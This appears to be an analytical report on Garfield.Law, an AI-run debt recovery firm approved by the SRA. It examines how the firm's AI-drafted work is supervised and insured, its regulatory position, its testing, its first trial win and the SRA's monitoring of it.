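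Several of the SRA's invented case studies closely resemble what could go wrong in an automated firm. In one, paralegals keep using a template for advice on leases after the developer has changed its standard terms. The partner in charge looks only at questions the paralegals bring to her, the error lasts more than five years, and the firm is fined £15,000. In another, a claims firm sends out identical letters that ignore information it already holds. Its supervisor can see the list of files but discusses them only when asked, and the fine is £30,000.

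The guidance has only two short paragraphs on AI, and none of its case studies involves it. Firms should consider what effective supervision of AI-generated work looks like, and should ensure "appropriate human review, scrutiny and professional judgement". An authorised individual must keep ultimate responsibility. These paragraphs are about supervising what AI produces, although Legal Futures described them as covering AI tools that support supervision. The SRA leaves firms to decide whether "appropriate" review means reading every document or a sample, which is the most important practical question for a firm whose system drafts everything.

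### Letters before a claim

Most of Garfield's letters do not raise the *Mazur* problem because they are sent before any court case exists. In *Baxter v Doble*, the High Court held that no step before the issue of a claim can be the conduct of litigation. The statutory definition covers issuing proceedings, commencing, prosecuting and defending "such proceedings", and performing functions ancillary to them, all of which presuppose a claim. The judge also declined to read the words more broadly because breaking this law is a crime. The Court of Appeal later listed pre-litigation work among the tasks unlikely to fall within the definition, although the parties had agreed on those items without arguing about them.

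Earlier work can still be evidence of what somebody was doing later. Doble drafted the landlord's claim before it was issued, which helped to show that she was doing more than clerical work when she sent it to the court.

Young told Legal Futures that 70% to 80% of letters before action lead to payment or another resolution without litigation. If so, most of Garfield's cases end before any reserved activity begins. He also said that much of the firm's work is "not within the regulatory framework in any event", but this is too broad, because Garfield is an authorised firm and the SRA expects such firms to supervise all the legal services they provide, reserved or not. The SRA's codes also forbid solicitors and firms to mislead clients, courts or anyone else, so a letter demanding money the debtor plainly did not owe could breach them even if no claim reached court.

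### What the insurance covers

Every SRA firm must have professional indemnity insurance, which pays when the firm is legally liable for a loss caused by its work. Under the SRA's *Participating Insurer's Agreement* for 2025–26, the policy must meet the SRA's minimum terms and come from an insurer that has signed the agreement. Garfield could not satisfy the rules with an ordinary technology policy that offered less than those terms.

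The SRA terms require a licensed body to have cover of at least £3 million for any one claim, not counting the cost of defending it. That figure comes from an undated copy of the terms and may have changed. It is 300 times the largest debt Garfield handles, so one client's loss is very unlikely to exceed the limit. But a fault in the software could affect many clients. If it cost 1,000 of them £7,000 each, the total would be £7 million, and the minimum cover would pay only £3 million of that if the insurer could treat their losses as a single claim.

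The SRA (2014) said the cover extended to all civil liability from private legal practice, with limited exceptions, and protected the firm's principals and employees as well as the firm. Cover depends on the firm's liability, so if a bad draft makes Garfield liable to a client, it should not matter whether a trainee or a language model wrote the draft.

Insurers may exclude only matters listed in the minimum terms. One permitted exclusion concerns cyber risks, infrastructure and data protection law, and an insurer might try to use it by describing a wrong AI output as a computer failure. The SRA called the exclusion's wording a "clarificatory" change, which suggests it did not intend to remove protection clients already had. The minimum terms therefore probably cover AI drafting errors, but it would be better if the SRA said so expressly.

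### A missed time limit

Suppose Maya has another unpaid invoice, for £7,000 and almost six years old. The system mistakes her contract for a deed and so overlooks the six-year limit, and nobody at Garfield notices. The firm issues the claim two months too late, the customer points this out, and the court dismisses the claim.

Maya's contract is with Garfield.Law Ltd, so the company is the obvious defendant. She cannot sue the software, and she has no contract with whoever supplied the language model. Young might also be personally liable if he had assumed responsibility to her for the advice, but she would have little reason to pursue him when the firm is insured. Her approval of the facts would be a poor defence for Garfield, because whether a contract is a deed is a legal question, and she was paying the firm to get such questions right.

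She might recover less than £7,000. Courts generally value a lost claim by its chance of success, so if she had an 80% chance of winning and being paid, her loss is about £5,600. If her customer was insolvent, she has lost almost nothing. The insurer responsible is the one covering Garfield when she makes her claim, or when Garfield first reports the problem, even if a different company insured the firm when the mistake happened. The policy may also have an excess, the first part of a loss that the firm pays itself. If the excess were more than £5,600, Garfield would pay the whole sum.

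Maya should complain to Garfield first. If that fails, she can go to the Legal Ombudsman, which handles complaints about authorised lawyers and firms from individuals and very small businesses. The Ombudsman told the court in *Baxter* that it had no power over unauthorised providers, so Doble's clients could not have done this. The minimum terms cover compensation that the Ombudsman awards but not an order to refund Garfield's fees, which the firm must pay itself. Maya could instead sue Garfield for negligence, possibly in the same small claims process. If Garfield had no insurance, the SRA's Compensation Fund might pay, according to the Legal Services Board's *Final Decision Notice* (2019), though its payments are discretionary.

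She can also report the firm to the SRA, which could discipline the firm but would not get her £5,600 back. The SRA would want to know why nobody caught the error and whether other clients were affected. A single slip in a well-supervised firm might lead to compensation but no discipline. The SRA can also act on a serious failure of supervision that has not yet harmed any client. For example, if Young had stopped checking the system's work altogether, he could face disciplinary action even if every claim had gone out on time.

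## Quality checks, confidentiality and the SRA's monitoring

If the Garfield system started giving debtors the wrong deadline for a reply, a solicitor who read a letter before it went out could catch the error in that letter, and software tests could reveal the fault that caused it. If the firm did neither, the SRA might still find out through its own monitoring. These checks are separate, so a firm could correct every bad letter by hand without fixing the fault, and the SRA could meet the firm regularly without seeing any letters.

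The SRA's news release covered all of them in only a few lines. It said the SRA had sought reassurance about quality checks, and it mentioned "supervision and monitoring processes", including extra oversight of claims in the launch phase. It did not make clear whether the firm or the SRA would carry out that oversight. Paul Philip added that the SRA itself would monitor the new model "closely". The SRA did not state how many documents anyone would check, what error rate it would accept or when the launch phase would end.

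### The launch phase

Young seems to have been mainly responsible for overseeing the launch. He told Legal Futures in May 2025 that the launch would be staggered and that he was following live claims through the system and watching every document. According to Legal Futures' *Lawyers using AI law firm to recover their debts*, he had agreed a "six-month stealth roll-out" with the SRA. He told the American Arbitration Association that he had wanted some claims to get well into the court process, to see how they did at each stage, before the firm became public knowledge.

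The quiet phase lasted less than eight weeks. Young said that journalists had noticed the firm and that the Financial Times had "somehow" found out. But the Law Gazette reported that the SRA had apparently given the newspaper the story over a bank holiday weekend, and Philip told his board in the SRA's *Chief Executive's Report* (2025) for July that "proactive media work" on the approval had produced 58 pieces of coverage. The SRA may have publicised the approval because the story was about to break anyway. The publicity came before the most useful part of the trial run. Garfield issued its first claim forms only after the public launch, so on 6 May nobody had yet seen how the system performed in real court proceedings.

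### Who reads the documents

The Law Gazette commented in May 2025 that Young could not keep checking everything himself if the system became popular. He planned to move to a "risk-based sampling approach" once he was confident in the results. After the *Mazur* ruling that autumn, he still said that a solicitor checked each document, and he told Legal Futures that the firm would add automated checks for accuracy and completeness.

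Young does not appear to have stated publicly in 2026 whether he still reads everything. Sampling became easier to justify that year, after the *Mazur* appeal and the SRA's revised supervision guidance, but he may not have needed it. According to Legal Futures, users had started more than 600 claims in just over a year by June 2026, or a little over two per working day. Even at five documents a claim, one solicitor could read a day's documents in a morning. Full checking was therefore feasible until at least mid-2026 and probably continued until then. It may be harder now, since The Lawyer Portal (2026) reports that visits to Garfield's website rose by more than 1,100% after its first trial win.

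Young estimates that 70% to 80% of letters before action resolve the matter and that debtors defend 2% to 5% of cases, which gives some idea of how the work would grow. Out of 1,000 such letters, 200 to 300 debts would remain unresolved, and some of those users would give up rather than sue. It is unclear whether the 2% to 5% refers to issued claims, which would mean at most 4 to 15 defended cases, or to all debts, which would mean 20 to 50.

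So most of the reading would be short, similar letters, with a few thick files that take far longer. Young said defended claims took the most checking time. A sensible approach would be to sample the letters and read the defended cases in full.

The 70% to 80% figure comes from the firm itself. It does not measure accuracy, because a debtor may well pay in response to a letter that overstates the interest.

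### What a sample can catch

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 of 1,000 documents are defective, and that a solicitor checks 100 at random and recognises every defect in them. The solicitor has about a 65% chance of finding at least one defective document, but on average catches only one of the ten, and the other nine go out. Checking about 260 documents would raise that chance to 95%, but would still miss about seven of the ten on average.

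Sampling works much better on a fault that affects many documents. If a bad template spoils 200 of the 1,000, a random sample of 100 will include 20 of them on average, and will almost certainly include at least one. This suits an automated firm, because software tends to repeat its mistakes. But sampling helps only if somebody then finds out what caused the error and looks for other documents affected by it.

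A risk-based sample can do better still if the firm has identified the right risks. Suppose it flags 50 of the 1,000 documents as risky, perhaps because they involve a counterclaim or a deed, and all ten defects are among them. A solicitor who reads those 50 and another 50 at random will catch all ten. If the defects are all among the 950 that looked routine, the solicitor will catch about one every two rounds. Garfield does not appear to have published what it would treat as risky.

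### Testing the system

Long told the American Arbitration Association that his team spent most of its time on testing, and only 30% to 40% on building the product. Besides ordinary software tests, the team runs conversations in which a language model simulates a user who may or may not have a small debt. Testers can run many of these conversations in parallel to see whether the system classifies each case correctly and where it gets stuck. Once the system has real users, other language models check their activity for signs that something went wrong and send the team feedback at all hours.

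This is more systematic than anything a small law firm would normally do, and it can reveal faults that no one reading single letters would notice. However, a simulated user can only raise problems that its designers anticipate or the model generates. If the simulated user and the system make the same legal error, the test may pass. Real users' behaviour is also an imperfect guide, since a person who does not know that a letter is wrong will carry on as normal.

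Young said in May 2025 that the firm could "track mathematically the quality of the results". The firm does not appear to have published any of those results.

### The Channel 4 comparison

In autumn 2025 Channel 4's *Dispatches* ran the best public comparison of Garfield with a human. It asked Garfield and a trainee solicitor, Charlotte Jaques, each to prepare a claim form and particulars of claim for a builder whose customer owed £4,500. Jaques's supervisor, Zainab Zaeem of the law firm Summerfield Browne, then assessed both sets of documents without knowing who had drafted which.

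| | Trainee | Garfield |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 4 hours | Under 10 minutes |
| Cost including VAT | £1,080 | £120 |
| Assessor's verdict | Preferred, for including more information | "A good attempt", but the judge "would have to ask quite a few questions" |

The builder said they would "definitely opt for the AI", which is understandable at a ninth of the price. Legal Futures reported that Zaeem's complaint was about missing information rather than false statements. Omissions are harder to catch when checking a draft, because the checker has to know the client's story well enough to notice what is missing.

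One claim and one assessor cannot establish an average, and Zaeem may have recognised her own trainee's style. It is also unclear whether Young checked Garfield's documents before Zaeem saw them. If he did not, the comparison tested only the software, not the firm's full service.

### The trial at Wandsworth

Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance HR consultant, used Garfield to claim £7,000 from a hospitality business. According to The Lawyer Portal, the original debt was about £5,000 and the rest was interest. The business instructed solicitors and counterclaimed for £1,500. Garfield produced the particulars of claim, the response to the counterclaim, the directions questionnaire (a form the court uses to plan the case), four witness statements and the trial bundle.

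Taquidir decided not to represent herself at trial. Young asked the clerks at a barristers' chambers for the names of junior barristers, Taquidir chose Dominic Li, and Garfield instructed him. The trial at Wandsworth County Court took three hours, though Young says a small claims trial usually takes one. The judge awarded Taquidir the full sum and dismissed the counterclaim.

Computer Weekly reports that the hearing took place on 14 May 2026. The Lawyer Portal and Owens (2026), in *A British AI law firm just won a court case*, give 22 June. But that is the date of Owens's article, which opens by placing the trial in the previous month.

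Taquidir's widely reported bill of about £400 covered only Garfield's fees. The Lawyer Portal describes it as £400 "plus disbursements", meaning payments to others, and lists court fees of £455 to issue a claim of this size and £345 for the hearing. That brings the total to about £1,200 before the barrister's fee, which does not appear to be public. In a small claim, a successful claimant can normally recover court fees from the loser, but not usually a barrister's fee. Garfield's price was still very low for a defended case with four witness statements.

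Accounts conflict on whether a lawyer supervised the preparation. Robbie (2026), in *AI law firm wins court case in legal profession first*, wrote that Garfield won "without a single lawyer overseeing the pre-trial work". Owens wrote that Garfield prepared every document "without any human lawyer involvement". Neither attributes the claim to anyone at the firm, and both contradict Young's assurance, only months earlier, that a solicitor checked each document.

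Young said of the trial that an AI product had "prepared the case right the way up to the front door of the court". A solicitor can still read what an AI product has prepared, but the reporters probably took "AI did the work" to mean that no lawyer was involved. Young was involved before the trial, because he helped to find the barrister. Most likely, the system drafted the documents and Young read them, though he does not appear to have confirmed this for Taquidir's case.

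The win shows that a disputed claim using Garfield's documents can reach judgment against an opponent with lawyers, but it is much weaker evidence of the documents' quality. Li said that the case depended on whether an oral agreement existed and what its terms were, so the judge probably had to decide whose evidence to believe, and Li's advocacy may have been decisive. The court has not published its judgment, and Slaughter and May noted that the public account of what the system did comes from Garfield.

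Young took the judge's silence about the AI-drafted papers as "a true compliment". The silence suggests they had no glaring fault. Li's opinion is more informative because he had to use the papers, though he was on the winning side. Legal Cheek reported that he called them "more than sufficient for the purposes of this trial".

A first win does not establish a success rate either. On Young's percentages, 600 claims would produce between two and 30 defended cases, and the firm does not appear to have published the outcomes of the others. A better test would be for independent solicitors to score a random sample of Garfield's files, including cases that settled or failed.

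### Confidentiality and conflicts of interest

The SRA gave no details of the processes that reassured it about confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Young said that the firm had designed the software around these duties "from day one" and that the regulator took comfort from this, but he did not explain how the design works.

Confidentiality depends partly on where clients' documents go. The Law Gazette described Garfield's language model as "enterprise grade". That usually means a business contract that limits what the supplier may do with customers' data, but Garfield does not appear to have published the terms. Slaughter and May reported that in *Munir*, a 2026 immigration case, the Upper Tribunal warned that lawyers who put confidential documents into open AI tools should be referred to the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator.

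Conflicts of interest are harder to deal with through a contract. New Law Journal (2025) describes Garfield as a "claimant-only firm", so it should never act for both sides of the same debt. But a debtor can also be a user. Suppose the building company that owes Maya, the electrician, £4,000 was renovating the office for a landlord, and it uses Garfield to recover its own unpaid bill from the landlord. The landlord complains about the wiring, and the company replies through Garfield that the wiring is sound. The company then refuses to pay Maya, saying the wiring is faulty.

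Garfield now holds a statement from one client that would badly damage that client's defence against another client. The SRA's codes require a solicitor to keep each client's affairs confidential and, with limited exceptions, to tell a client anything the solicitor knows that is material to the client's case. Young could not do both here, so Garfield would have to stop acting for at least one of the two clients, and possibly both.

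Large firms can sometimes protect confidential information by keeping two teams apart. That is impossible if one solicitor reads every document, so Young's thorough checking makes confidentiality harder to protect.

Unrelated debts can also cause problems. Garfield can import invoices and other data from a user's accounting software. If the building company had connected its accounts, Garfield might hold data showing that the company was about to run out of money, which Maya would want to know before paying a court fee. Garfield must therefore base the view on solvency it gives her on public records, not on what another client has uploaded.

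Software should be good at spotting the simple cases. Long said that the system already reads company numbers from invoices, and it could compare each debtor's number with those of existing users. Sole traders with common names and companies under the same ownership are harder to match. The chance of an overlap between debtors and users rises with the number of users, who already include tradespeople, large companies, accountants and medical consultants.

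### The SRA's monitoring

Most of what is known about the SRA's monitoring comes from the firm. Young told the American Arbitration Association in August 2025 that Garfield had quarterly check-ins with the SRA and shared feedback as far as client confidentiality allowed. Long mentioned reports on "user journeys", which track the routes that people take through the system. This is probably more contact than most firms of Garfield's size get. But a user-journey report can show where people abandon their claims without showing whether the letters sent to debtors were correct.

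The SRA's own papers contain very little about its monitoring of Garfield. In the SRA's *Chief Executive's Report* (2025) for April, Philip gave the board two paragraphs on the authorisation and no plan for monitoring the firm. His July report covered the publicity. In September, the SRA's *Chief Executive's Report* (2025) mentioned Garfield because the Prime Minister's AI adviser had praised the approval at a Downing Street meeting. The SRA's *Chief Executive's Report* (2026) for January does not mention the firm. By then Sarah Rapson had replaced Philip, who had promised to monitor the firm closely.

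Later documents add little. The SRA's *Financial Statements for the year ended 31 October 2025* mentions the approval alongside a general remark about the need to protect the public. The summer entries in the SRA's *Latest news releases and statements* (2026) include an invitation to apply to a government-funded AI Growth Lab, which helps developers deal with existing rules, but no findings about Garfield. The SRA also does not appear to have announced special monitoring for LawFairy.

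The SRA may still have kept its promise, because regulators rarely publish what they learn from supervising one firm. But a tiny firm with no publicly known complaints would not be an obvious priority when the SRA's staff had more urgent work. In September 2025 the SRA was investigating 76 firms over high-volume consumer claims, and it paused its thematic reviews, which examine one issue across many firms, to support that work. Reports of possible misconduct had risen by 27% in a year, to an average of 1,303 a month.

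The collapse of PM Law, a group of 12 law firms that shut down in February 2026 amid a suspected £40 million fraud, shows how the SRA can hold information without using it. *SRA review lays bare missed opportunities to act earlier on PM Law* (Rose, 2026) reports the findings of an independent review that the SRA commissioned. The SRA had investigated firms in the group in 2023 and 2025, but the officer who made the 2025 visit did not know about the earlier investigation. The reviewers' central criticism was "a failure to aggregate information". Garfield is far smaller and simpler, and nobody has suggested that it is dishonest, but quarterly meetings still do little good unless somebody at the SRA compares what the firm reports with complaints, court decisions and its earlier assurances.

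In the SRA's announcement of its draft plan for 2026/27, Rapson said that the SRA must "change how we work". Forbes Solicitors' *From Enforcement to Supervision* reports that the SRA described its existing model as "largely reactive, enforcement-led" and proposed a dedicated supervision function. The SRA had already built a first version of a "law firm profiler", which gives staff a single page of key data on each of the 9,000 firms it regulates. For Garfield, the most useful entries would be the share of documents a solicitor reads, the errors found and any change of language model. Conventional firms have no reason to report most of these, so the SRA would probably have to ask Garfield for them.
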